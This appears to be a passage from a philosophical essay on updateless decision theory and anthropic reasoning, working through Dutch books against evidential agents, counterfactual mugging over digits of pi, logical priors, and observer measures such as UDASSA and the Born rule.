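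People who leave the probability at one half are called halfers. Christopher Hitchcock gave a Dutch book against them too, but it works only on halfers who follow CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, replies that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem. Halving and EDT also appear together in game theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a player forgets earlier moves, and one of its two equilibrium concepts combines EDT with a generalised form of halving.

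Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, showed that this pairing is also vulnerable to a Dutch book. In his version, Beauty always wakes twice, on Monday and Tuesday, and sees only the colour of her room. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour. If she accepts every bet, her results are as follows.

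| Rooms on Monday and Tuesday | Bet before the experiment | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, white | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the last row and leaves the other three equally likely, and halfers and their opponents agree on that. In two of the three she also wakes in a black room. Nothing distinguishes white from black except the colour, so she takes her choice now as evidence of what she does there. Accepting is worth

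⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4,

and she accepts. By the prior, always accepting the waking bets is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. She has gone wrong because seeing white excludes the one case in which accepting in a black room loses money, yet she still counts her black-room choices in the cases where they win. A CDT agent ignores the black room, values the bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and refuses.

An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room tells her anything about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to believe. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a reason the side matters. The bookie needs no information that Beauty lacks, and she will accept the bets even if he explains his whole strategy beforehand. Memory loss isn't essential either, since two psychological twins who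 share a bank account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black, lose money in the same way.

Finnveden concludes that EDT agents should do no empirical updating at all. Conitzer takes his argument as a serious objection to EDT itself. Both writers accept that a guaranteed loss reveals a mistake, but they disagree about which premise is wrong.

The case also complicates the contrast between large and small worlds. Two wakings are enough to cause the problem, so updating is safe in a small world only if the agent has no copies at all, including later selves who will have forgotten this one. More copies can help. If thousands of Beauties play, each with her own coins, seeing a white room doesn't rule out any of the ways the other games might have gone. A Beauty who cares about everyone's winnings therefore sees that accepting loses an average of 3 per game, and she refuses.

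### Buy and copy

In another of Finnveden's examples, the agent creates the copies itself. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent cares only about how much money reaches a certain charity, and it can cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind. It considers a policy of buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies with the same evidence it has now.

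If the ticket wins, 1,001 observers will have had the agent's present evidence, and if it loses, only one will. SIA weights the two outcomes accordingly. Given that the agent follows the policy, its probability of winning is

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 ≈ 91%.

An agent that combines EDT with SIA therefore expects buying and copying to raise $91 for the charity, compared with $10 from donating the ticket money directly. The ticket's expected value under the prior is $1.

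The agent counts the copies only once here, when it works out its probability of winning. The copies donate nothing, so they don't multiply the prize. Jesse Clifton agrees that buying and copying is bad, but attributes this to EDT. An EDT agent chooses whatever act would be the best news, and making copies is good news about the lottery without making a win any likelier. He thinks FDT would avoid the policy, and that the extra weight SIA gives to worlds with more copies should be judged separately from any decision theory. He also doesn't find the updating agent's behaviour in the calculator bet obviously wrong.

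Giving up either premise would stop the agent from buying the ticket. An EDT agent that used minimal SSA would leave the chance of winning at 1%, because someone with its evidence exists whether it wins or loses. A CDT agent could accept SIA and still refuse, because making copies after a win doesn't cause the win.

### Updating for its own sake

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent who combines EDT with SIA can take both of Briggs's bets, but denies that this is a reason not to update. Such objections assume that a rule for forming beliefs is reasonable only if an agent who acts on those beliefs doesn't lose out as a result. He calls this assumption "pragmatism" and sees little reason to accept it.

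On Sunday, Beauty can see that taking both bets will cost her $2. If she can commit then, EDT tells her to commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she wakes up believing tails is more likely, and the second bet looks good to her whether or not she took the first. The certain loss comes from taking both bets, and she never gets to make a single choice about whether to take both. DiGiovanni has no further argument against someone who takes it as basic that choices should be optimal according to the prior, but he thinks a Dutch book is supposed to give a reason for that view, and this one presupposes it.

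He also objects to letting beliefs depend on values and decision theory. The calculator bet goes wrong only for an agent that follows EDT and cares about its copies. If that were a reason not to update, a generous person and a selfish one with the same calculator should give X different probabilities, and someone torn between CDT and EDT should perhaps update halfway. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) illustrates the objection with a man who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing feels right, and then concludes that the winning outcomes must be the likely ones. The man reasons backwards, because beliefs are supposed to justify choices. The essay suggests that most Dutch book arguments may fail by this standard.

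Christiano's position can accommodate some of this. An agent could say that X is 99% likely when asked what it expects, and still use 50% when it adds up the consequences of a policy for all its copies. But it would then no longer choose by its own best estimate of what is true, and DiGiovanni finds maximising expected value by updated beliefs appealing in its own right.

His positive case for updating starts from what "I" refers to. Suppose that it refers to a first-person perspective which could equally well have been that of any observer in a world. The probability that I observe o in world w is then

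P(I exist in w) × the share of observers in w who observe o.

SSA with all observers in the reference class assumes that I was bound to exist in any suitable world, whereas SIA assumes that I was more likely to exist in worlds with more observers. In the calculator bet, both give X a probability of 99%. Minimal SSA assumes instead that I was always going to be the observer I am. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with this idea, but he rejects choosing between these assumptions by seeing which one leads to good bets when combined with EDT.

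Minimal SSA doesn't always bet well either. In a case he adapts from Joe Carlsmith, ten people stand in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them at random receives a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Suppose that anyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth

½ × ⅒ × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25

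to each person. Someone who sees her red jacket and uses minimal SSA leaves heads at one half. If she were sure that the others would choose as she does, and cared about their money, she would count ten losers on tails and refuse. But they may differ from her in ways she can't detect, or she may care only about herself. If she counts only her own money, she values the bet at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2 and accepts. SIA would have given tails a probability of ten in eleven, made the bet worth about −$0.45, and led her to refuse.

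An EDT agent that uses minimal SSA thus takes the number of others into account only through its influence over them, so it gives them too little weight when that influence is weak. Someone who ranks whole policies by the prior avoids this problem, because she uses the −$0.25. The case is therefore a reason to doubt that minimal SSA can substitute for updatelessness, but it doesn't help a Beauty who has accepted both of Briggs's bets.

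In the comments, Wei Dai raises a different worry. Agents often do better by committing now to ignore what they will learn later, so most agents in the universe may eventually stop updating on new evidence. Dai thinks it would be strange if almost nobody used the correct way to form beliefs. DiGiovanni doesn't find this strange, because those agents are bound by commitments their earlier selves made, and he isn't bound by any such commitment.

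### Acting on a prior one does not have

Giving up updating is also harder than it sounds. Finnveden is sympathetic to EDT and persuaded that it goes wrong when combined with updating, and he thinks a similar problem arises when agents update on proofs. He can't solve this by keeping his prior and never changing it, because he doesn't have a complete prior. He can give a probability when asked, but the probabilities he would give on different occasions would contradict one another. To turn them into a coherent prior, he would have to reason and learn, and he doesn't know which kinds of reasoning he could use without double counting.

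This has made him less happy with EDT, because he knows his current beliefs better than his prior. A CDT agent can act on its current beliefs without falling for bets like Conitzer's. Clifton would look for a theory based on counterfactuals, such as FDT, that doesn't require going back to the prior. But Finnveden doubts that FDT clearly does better here, and the calculator bet supports his doubt. An FDT agent that updated to 99% and then counted the effects of its decision on every copy that saw "true" would get the same +0.88N dollars and take the bet.

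## Whether impossible worlds can exist or matter

An agent that updates on a coin toss rules out a world that could have been actual, while one that updates on a proof rules out something that was never possible. If the weight of a ruled-out world depends on how real that world is, a contradictory world should get no weight. Yet some arguments for updatelessness apply to proofs as well as to coin tosses.

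### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov followed up his original puzzle with logical counterfactual mugging, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega has worked out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 if it expected the agent to hand over $100 on an even digit. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. A logically updateless agent still pays after calculating the digit, because it sets aside what it has proved or computed.

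The coin could have landed heads without contradiction, but the 10,000th digit couldn't have been odd, because its value follows from the definition of pi. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so if we add "the digit is odd" to what we can prove about pi, it follows that the agent would pay Omega and also that it would refuse. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use "counterpossibles" for questions about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. They think generally intelligent agents that are part of their own environment need a decision theory that can handle such questions.

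Wei Dai doubts that metaphysics can help here. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he says that setting aside observations fits well with Platonism or modal realism (the view that all possible worlds exist), but that it seems to make no sense to say that all impossible worlds exist too. The first versions of his UDT update on logic, and he isn't satisfied with how UDT 2 tried to change this. A large world doesn't help either, because the digit is even for every copy of the agent.

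Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth couldn't have been different. He suggested, among other things, treating the position of the digit as random. If Omega had picked the 10,001st digit, which is 5, it would have found an odd digit without any contradiction. But this works only if the digit belongs to some larger class from which Omega might have drawn. A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit with the 10,000th positive integer, or simply with zero. Someone should pay in the zero case only if they think of zero as a number picked at random rather than simply as zero.

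### Programs that outgrow their creators

The case for setting proofs aside is easiest to see when one agent designs another. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi writes a program that can. The program will face Omega, and the AI will keep whatever it wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would take this bet writes a program that pays. But the digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, so when it pays, it seems to be giving up money for the sake of a world where arithmetic is different.

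*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the same conflict and suggests that the program should inherit a "logical prior" from its less capable creators. It would use this prior when dealing with Omega but calculate the digit as usual when offered an ordinary bet.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a way to get similar behaviour without impossible worlds. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent then picks a policy for using whatever a longer run will reveal. Because it is still unsure of the digit, it picks a policy of paying, which it follows even after learning that the digit is even. This is again an imagined commitment, placed at an early stage of reasoning instead of an earlier date, and the agent still has to decide how early. If it stops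 the inductor too soon, its probabilities for everything else will also be poor when it chooses its policy.

### What Omega has to simulate

Martín Soto, who wrote the technical report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023) with Abram Demski and Alex Appel, points out that it is harder for Omega to simulate what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different than if a coin had landed differently. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's decision algorithm on the observation "tails" and see what it does. If a digit of pi is odd, Omega can tell a simulated agent that it is even, but the agent may calculate the digit, find that it is odd and conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter the agent's calculation to give an even result, and Soto argues that there is no principled way to decide which part of the agent's computation to alter.

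The best policy depends on which kind of simulation Omega runs. Consider an agent that always checks the digit and pays only if it finds that the digit is odd. If Omega merely lies to the simulated agent, this policy wins $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even, so by the prior it is worth

½ × $10,000 = $5,000,

which is $50 more than always paying. If Omega also alters the calculation, the simulated agent finds an even digit and refuses. The policy is then worth nothing, and always paying is still worth $4,950. So the agent should set its calculation aside only if it faces the second kind of Omega.

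Schmied grants that this is a technical problem but not that it is a philosophical one. Some part of the agent must be computing the parity, so it makes sense in principle to ask what would happen if that part gave a different answer. This is plausible for a program like Nesov's, which has a separate procedure for digits of pi whose output Omega can replace, but less so for a mind whose arithmetic is spread through everything it does. One sceptic suggested trying to find the right part in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. And if Omega has to make zero odd, it may have to change so much that we can no longer learn from the result what this agent would do.

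A commenter on Nesov's post concluded that there is an objective answer to what an agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, because one can run the agent on that input. The commenter saw no objective answer to what the agent would do if an odd digit *were* even, because that depends on how someone wrote Omega.

Under one proposed rule, Omega assumes that the digit is even, looks for a proof that the agent pays and a proof that it refuses, and believes the shorter one. If the digit is odd, both proofs exist, but the shorter one will usually follow the agent's code instead of using the contradiction. The rule fails if someone finds a very short proof that the digit is odd, because a proof that uses the contradiction is then shorter, and the agent can lose the prize through no fault of its own.

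Another option is to make the predictor ignorant. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent knows a bit that the predictor doesn't. The agent can take 5 or 10, and when the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take 5 if the bit were 0. The predictor can consider both values without altering anyone's mind, because it doesn't know which is right. But the agent still has to act as if it didn't know the bit.

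FDT faces these problems too, since its agents ask what would follow if a fixed function had a different output. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a full statement of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats the problem as mostly settled if some remaining mathematics works out.

### A mistaken observer in a consistent world

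Schmied replies to Wei Dai that recognising a logical fact is an experience, and experiences can mislead. Nobody can hold the whole calculation of a distant digit of pi in mind at once. An agent that believes the digit is even might therefore be a freak observer with a false belief, while in reality the digit is odd and Omega is deciding whether to pay someone. The agent supposes that reality is consistent and that it may have got the arithmetic wrong, so it never has to think that an impossible world is real.

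Wei Dai had suggested something similar in the comments on Nesov's post. If Omega makes its predictions by altering the agent's code, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or the agent itself is the altered version in Omega's simulation, so it should act as if it didn't know. The doubt is large here because an odd digit guarantees that Omega will run a simulation in which the agent finds an even one, whereas Schmied's freak observers arise only by chance.

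That difference matters because doubting one's arithmetic isn't like believing in other branches. If the digit is even, it is even in every branch, and no version of the agent receives the $10,000. Paying is then insurance against the agent's own mistake, and with Nesov's amounts it is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above about 1%. If the chance is one in a million, the expected value of the prize is one cent. An agent that pays anyway must still give "odd" the weight it had before the calculation, and the mere possibility of a mistake doesn't justify that.

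In a large world, an agent that updates by minimal SSA has a better reason to pay. The digit resembles a single coin tossed for the whole universe, and some copies of the agent will miscalculate it whether it is odd or even, so the agent keeps its probability that the digit is odd at one half.

This reason disappears if nobody could have the agent's evidence by mistake. Schmied concedes that his answer might fail for an enhanced agent that can hold the whole calculation in its head, as most of us can with 2 + 2 = 4. A confused observer might feel just as sure, but if having the agent's experience requires carrying out the proof, no observer in a world with an odd digit could have it. Schmied notes that the agent calculates and decides at different moments, so it may be relying on a false memory. This reply works only if the agent can't keep the proof in mind while it decides.

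He is willing to give the other parity less weight when the calculation is short or the agent is very capable. But a sufficiently capable program would then refuse to pay Omega, even though its less capable creator would have wanted it to.

### Two propositions and one proof

In the calculator bet, the evidence about mathematics could be wrong. An example from the comments on Christiano's post shows that updating on a valid proof can cause a similar problem. Let Y1 and Y2 be independent mathematical statements, each with a probability of 50%, and let X be the statement that both are true. Half of the agent's many copies try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Every copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, and no copy has time to try both.

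An agent that proves Y1 raises its probability for X from 25% to 50%, which would normally lead it to bet on X at even odds. It will accept worse odds if it follows EDT, cares about all the copies' winnings and expects everyone who has proved a statement to bet as it does. If X is true, all the copies will bet and win. If X is false, Y2 must be false, so only the half that proved Y1 will bet, and they will lose. The agent therefore thinks it has twice as much at stake if X is true, and it will risk up to $2 to win $1.

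The table shows the combined result for two copies, one trying to prove each statement. By the prior, the four cases are equally likely.

| True statements | Copies that bet | Result if each risks $2 to win $1 | Result if each risks $1 to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 and Y2 | 2 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Only Y1 | 1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Only Y2 | 1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Neither | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | −$0.50 | $0 |

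An agent that has proved Y1 leaves out the case where only Y2 is true, and the remaining cases balance at 2:1. To get back to even odds, it has to count a loss in that case, even though it has proved the case impossible and no copy of it suffers the loss, however large the world is.

A bookie can exploit this. Before the agent tries its proof, he offers a bet that pays the agent $1.10 if its statement is true and X is false, but costs it $1 if X is true. If the proof succeeds, he offers a second bet that pays the agent $0.70 if X is true, but costs it $1.20 if X is false. The agent accepts both bets. It loses 30 cents if X is true, loses 10 cents if its statement is true but X is false, and breaks even if its statement is false.

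An agent that updates could reply that Y1 is true, so it needn't worry about a case where it is false. This reply is hard to answer if the game happens only once. But if the copies play it with thousands of different pairs of statements, the second statement will be the only true one in about a quarter of them. Those losses are real, and at 2:1 the two copies lose an average of 50 cents per pair. Counting the impossible case for one pair then helps the agent choose a good policy for all of them. As with Nesov's random digit, other mathematical facts take the place of the impossible world.

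The commenter who gave the example considers the case against updating on proofs somewhat weaker than the case against updating on observations. The buy-and-copy lottery doesn't seem to carry over to proofs, and situations like this one are rarer than those involving unreliable evidence, such as a calculator's output. The example also requires the agent to expect copies that proved a different statement to choose as it does. If it thinks its choice is linked only to those that proved Y1, it still bets at even odds after updating. Another commenter noted that the example has the same structure as Conitzer's coloured rooms, with proving Y1 or Y2 in place of waking in a white or black room. That suggests the problem comes from which copies the agent counts, and would arise with either proofs or observations.

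### Caring about a contradiction

If a world's weight measures how much an agent cares about it, proving that the world is impossible needn't reduce that weight to zero. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers giving an AI fixed "logical degrees of caring", which would reflect its creator's values. The AI could know that the digit is even and still make sacrifices for the versions of itself that would have existed if the digit were odd.

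A commenter called this a "type error". An agent can care about physical worlds, and perhaps about abstract structures, but mathematical statements only describe structures. In the earlier Game of Life example, someone can go on hoping that the creatures survive after the computer is off because the rules settle what would happen to them. But nothing settles what would happen if an even digit were odd, since both a happy ending and a disaster follow from the contradiction. To care about such a world, someone would first have to choose which of its consequences to keep, which is the problem Soto raised about Omega. That choice would leave a consistent story or program, which they could care about without caring about anything impossible.

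Appealing to what the agent cares about therefore explains its payment only a little better than appealing to what exists. An agent can still care about an impossible world after seeing the proof, but there has to be something there for it to care about. This isn't required if the agent pays because it chose its policy before it knew the digit.

Someone who prefers either of the other readings could be partly updateless, not updating on observations but updating on everything they compute. A reader proposed this in a discussion with Soto, arguing that it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking. The reader agreed that such an agent would do badly in worlds full of logical counterfactual muggings, but doubted that these would be common. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between computing and observing, and that other agents might still gain by not updating on their computations.

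Schmied gives a reason why the distinction may be hard to maintain. An agent that knows the laws and starting conditions of its deterministic universe could in principle calculate whether Omega will blackmail it. It would then learn nothing from the threat that it couldn't have computed, and an agent that used everything it computed would pay.

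## How much weight each observer gets

An agent may decide that every possible world exists or matters to some degree, even worlds its evidence has ruled out, but it still needs to know the degrees. In the earlier blackmail case, for example, it refuses only if universes without the threat have more than about one eleventh of the measure of universes with it. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* adds that the "weight of existence" of each possibility is what matters, and that an agent needn't even ask whether its present situation exists.

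### Why counting is not enough

In a finite world, an agent can weigh groups of observer-moments by counting them. If 600 see heads and 400 see tails, heads gets 60% of the weight. In an infinite world, infinitely many may see heads and infinitely many may see tails, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. If we line the observers up so that heads and tails alternate, half of any long stretch sees heads. If we line up the same observers with two heads before each tails, two thirds do. Both lines include everyone, because there is always another observer of each kind to put in next.

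One could instead count the observers inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. This works if the observers all share one space and the proportions of different kinds of observers converge as the sphere expands. It can't compare observers in separate universes, because distance between them isn't defined.

The weights on an infinite list of observer-moments can't all be equal if they must add up to one. Equal positive weights add up to infinity, and weights of zero add up to zero. Unequal weights such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on can add up to one, but they make some observer-moments count for more than others, even if their experiences are identical.

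A measure that an agent can use needs a finite total and a definite ratio between any two groups its choice affects. If the agent also uses the measure to form expectations, the weights must match the frequencies that physicists record in experiments, and freak observers must not get most of the weight. If they did, the agent should expect its experience to become incoherent at any moment.

### Weighing observers by their descriptions

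UDASSA is an attempt at such a measure. The name combines the "universal distribution" with the "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the idea on a mailing list and later gave it up in favour of UDT.

The universal distribution starts with a universal machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding it random bits. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), since each bit has an even chance of being right. The weight of an output x is the probability that the machine produces it:

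m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

summed over all programs p that output x. To keep the total from exceeding one, no program may be the beginning of another. In *On the Universal Distribution*, Joe Carlsmith uses a three-sided coin instead, with a third symbol alongside 0 and 1, so each extra digit divides a program's probability by three.

UDASSA applies this formula to observer-moments, treating each as a string of bits. Under the self-selection assumption, an observer should then reason as if its present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with these weights as the probabilities. In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney assumes that only "information objects" exist, including universes, observers and integers, and that the universal distribution determines the measure of each.

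Finney suspects that most of our weight comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe and the other picks an observer out of it, much as an address picks out a house. Suppose that 500 bits describe a universe, that another 100 bits locate Carol's present experience in it, and that Dan's takes 103. Counting only these programs, Carol's weight is 2^(−600) and Dan's is 2^(−603), so the ratio of Dan's weight to Carol's is

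2^(−603) / 2^(−600) = 2^(−3) = ⅛.

An agent that cared about people in proportion to this measure would take $7 from Dan to give Carol $1. Eight copies of Dan, each with its own 103-bit address, would together get as much weight as Carol. In an infinite row of copies, the addresses keep getting longer, so the total weight stays finite.

A very short program can generate every computable universe by running all other programs in turn. But an observer's address then has to specify a universe as well as a place within it, which takes roughly as many extra bits as the shorter program saved.

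In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano applies UDASSA to a puzzle about copying. A computer two atoms thick simulates a mind, and someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick. If we count minds, one becomes two at some point during the split, and it is hard to say when. Under UDASSA, each copy takes one more bit to locate than the original did, which halves its weight, so the total weight stays the same throughout.

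But this also means that a mind on a thick computer weighs twice as much as the same mind on a thin one. Suppose someone offers the mind on the thick computer a choice between moving to the thin one and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation is shut down. Both options halve the mind's expected weight, so by this measure it should be indifferent, although it wouldn't notice the move and might not survive the coin toss.

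Christiano also thinks description length can explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains, even in an infinite universe. A planet near a star early in cosmic history might have a fairly short address, whereas a chance fluctuation in the distant future would need a very long one. But if the shortest way to find an observer were to pick points at random from all of space and time, Boltzmann brains could still dominate in a universe that lasts long enough.

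### The choice of machine

Like any simplicity prior, UDASSA depends on the choice of programming language, or universal machine, but this choice can change the weights only by a limited factor. If a program of c bits makes machine B imitate machine A, every weight on B is at least 2^(−c) times the corresponding weight on A. Finney regards this agreement up to a constant factor as a reason to treat the universal distribution as the natural choice, perhaps the only one.

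The factor is 1,024 for a ten-bit translator and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit one. This does limited harm in forecasting, because enough observations will outweigh any fixed factor. But when we use the weights to compare people, no later evidence corrects them, so if Carol weighs 1,000 times as much as Dan on one machine and the same as Dan on another, the disagreement is permanent. Someone could design a machine that prints their own present experience whenever the first bit is 1 and otherwise works normally, which would give them at least half of all the weight.

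Carlsmith illustrates his doubts with numbered rooms. Someone wakes once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, remembering neither waking during the other. Suppose that the shortest address of each waking is its room number in binary. The number 2 takes one more digit than the number 1, so on Carlsmith's machine the person in Room 1 has three times the weight. Anyone who wakes should therefore be 75% confident of being in Room 1. A bet that wins $30 in Room 1 and loses $70 in Room 2 then looks worth

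0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5.

Both wakings accept it, and together they lose $40. If the rooms had been numbered 0 and 1, the addresses would have had the same length and neither waking would have accepted it.

Carlsmith grants that this is a caricature, because room numbers are very unlikely to provide the shortest addresses. He is more troubled that nobody knows what the shortest addresses are. Sleeping Beauty's probability for heads, for example, depends on them. If the shortest program for each of her wakings has n bits, heads gets a weight of 2^(−n) and tails, with two wakings, gets twice that, so her probability for heads is one third, as under SIA. But perhaps the program picks at random from the wakings in a world. After tails it then needs an extra bit to specify which one, so the two wakings get the same total weight as the single waking after heads, and her probability for heads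 is one half. UDASSA therefore doesn't settle the dispute between SIA and SSA until someone finds the shortest programs.

He also asks why he isn't a quark if simple things get more weight. Finney saw that his own theory seems to suggest one might be a table or the number 3, and answered that we should compare ourselves only with objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This answer brings back something like the reference class in SSA, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

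Carlsmith is open to the universal distribution as a model of ideal reasoning, but sceptical that it helps much with questions about observers. He accepts that it handles infinite worlds better than SIA does, and that any well-behaved measure over such worlds must give some observers more weight than others. But he thinks room numbers and wire thickness are poor reasons for doing so.

The formula may also leave out things that could exist. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, discusses Wei Dai's thought experiment about halting oracles, devices that could determine whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so the universal distribution gives such devices zero weight, whichever machine is used to define it. Finney notes that this counts against making the distribution the foundation of a multiverse, unless we are absolutely certain that halting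 oracles can't exist.

### Simplicity, amplitude and concern

Quantum mechanics provides another kind of weight. A quantum state gives each possible outcome of a measurement an amplitude, which may be a complex number. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. According to the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur, each in a different branch, and the Born rule gives the weight of each branch.

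Experiments support these weights over counting. Suppose physicists repeat this measurement 1,000 times. If we count every possible sequence of results once, nearly all the sequences contain the first outcome about 500 times. If we weight the sequences by the Born rule, nearly all the weight is on those that contain it about 360 times, which is what physicists would record. The ratio of the weights is therefore a discovered fact, and an agent can't change it by preferring a different ratio.

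It is less clear why an agent should expect, or care about, branches in proportion to these weights. Andrew Gleason proved that in all but the simplest quantum systems, the Born rule is the only way to assign probabilities to outcomes if each outcome's probability doesn't depend on which alternatives the experimenter measures alongside it. Physicists call this assumption noncontextuality. Randall (2014) thinks Gleason's proof is already adequate, and argues that the assumption is harmless if we interpret probabilities algorithmically and treat them as objective.

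Description length might reproduce the Born rule. A branch with a probability of ⅛ could have a three-bit address, which would give it the same relative weight under both measures. This works only if the shortest way of picking out a branch follows the squared amplitudes. In support of this, the squares keep adding up to one as a quantum state evolves, whereas the sizes of the amplitudes would need rescaling at every moment. But the argument explains the Born rule only if the machine used to measure description length doesn't already favour it.

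It is harder to say whether simplicity weights are facts. Finney includes the universal distribution in his account of what exists, which would make its weights facts. They would then depend on which machine is the right one, and nobody knows how to find that out. An agent that picks a machine for its convenient language has made a choice, even if everything after that is mathematics. One defender of UDASSA concedes that for any computable rule for how much extra copies should count, there is a machine that follows it.

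If the weights express how much the agent cares about each observer, they are more of a choice, because they depend on the agent's values, though it may be unable to change those values at will. The agent can use the universal distribution where it likes the results and depart from it elsewhere, for example by caring equally about minds on thick and thin computers. It doesn't have to believe that Room 1 contains more of anything. But Carlsmith finds it ethically dubious to care 27 times as much about someone in Room 1 as about someone in Room 10, when both are equally real and able to suffer.

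The Born rule has the best claim to be a fact about how much weight observers get, but it covers only the branches of a quantum state. It doesn't assign a weight to a universe with different laws, or to a world in which a digit of pi is different. An agent can weight all computable universes by simplicity, or weight anything it can describe by how much it cares about it, but experiments provide much less of a check on these weights.

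### Starting from the next experience

UDASSA weighs observer-moments without linking them into lives. Suppose someone copies an agent and then copies the copy, so three people exist at the end. UDASSA can assign a weight to each of them, but it can't settle whether the agent should have expected to remain the original with probability one half, because the first copying was an even split, or one third, because there are now three people.

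The physicist Markus Müller begins with what an observer should expect to experience next, without first assuming an external world. He calls this view algorithmic idealism. He represents the observer's present state as a string of bits and uses algorithmic probability to give the chance of each possible next state. States that a short program can produce from the present one are more likely to follow it.

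The theory then predicts that the world will appear stable. Imagine an observer whose experience has followed a simple regularity for 1,000 steps. A program that breaks the regularity at the next step must be longer than one that continues it, because it has to specify when the break happens, which takes about ten bits, and what happens instead. Those ten bits alone make the break about 1,000 times less likely. Over time, the observer should therefore expect to see what someone in a world with simple laws would see.

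In this theory, the number of freak observers doesn't affect what an observer should expect. A person on Earth and a Boltzmann brain in exactly the same state should expect the same things, because their expectations depend only on that state. Müller concludes that one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many of them there are. He also argues that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end the experience of those inside it.

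Müller proposes these chances as a law that holds whatever anyone prefers, so they would be facts. They still depend on the choice of universal machine, but less so if the observer's state includes a growing record of what it has seen.

His theory is less helpful to an agent facing Omega. An agent that has seen the coin land tails has little reason to expect $10,000 in its next experience, so if it cares only about its own future, it keeps the $100. It might also care about a version of itself that saw heads, but it can't work out how much weight to give that version from the chances of its own next experience. Anyone who uses a measure to justify paying the $100 needs weights for comparing observers who will never become one another.

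### Paying Omega by measure

Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging cares about people in proportion to their measure, and let r be the measure of the heads branch divided by that of the tails branch. Like the degree of concern k earlier, r gives the heads branch a weight w of r/(1 + r), so with Nesov's amounts the agent pays if r is more than 1/100. The advice to be updateless doesn't specify the agent's prior, but once the agent has a measure, it can work out whether to pay.

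| Measure and coin | r | Branch weight w | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born rule, fair quantum coin | 1 | 50% | +$4,950 |
| Born rule, coin that lands heads in one branch in a million | About 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001% | −$99.99 |
| Simplicity, heads universe takes 3 more bits | 1/8 | 11% | +$1,022 |
| Simplicity, heads universe takes 6 more bits | 1/64 | 1.5% | +$55 |
| Simplicity, heads universe takes 7 more bits | 1/128 | 0.8% | −$22 |

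The coin that lands heads in one branch in a million is close to Nesov's deterministic coin. An updateless agent that hasn't seen the result gives heads a probability of one half because it doesn't know how the coin will land. If it weighs only quantum branches, it should refuse to pay, because almost nobody is in the heads branch to benefit. If it also weighs universes with different starting conditions, the coin may land heads in a universe whose description is about as long as this one's. If so, w is back to about one half, and the agent pays.

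In the simplicity rows, the agent pays if the heads universe takes six more bits to describe and refuses if it takes seven. Changing the universal machine could easily make a difference of one bit. Two agents could therefore both follow EDT, care about everyone in proportion to measure and agree on every observation, yet disagree about paying because they measure description length in different programming languages.

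### Whether anything has been gained

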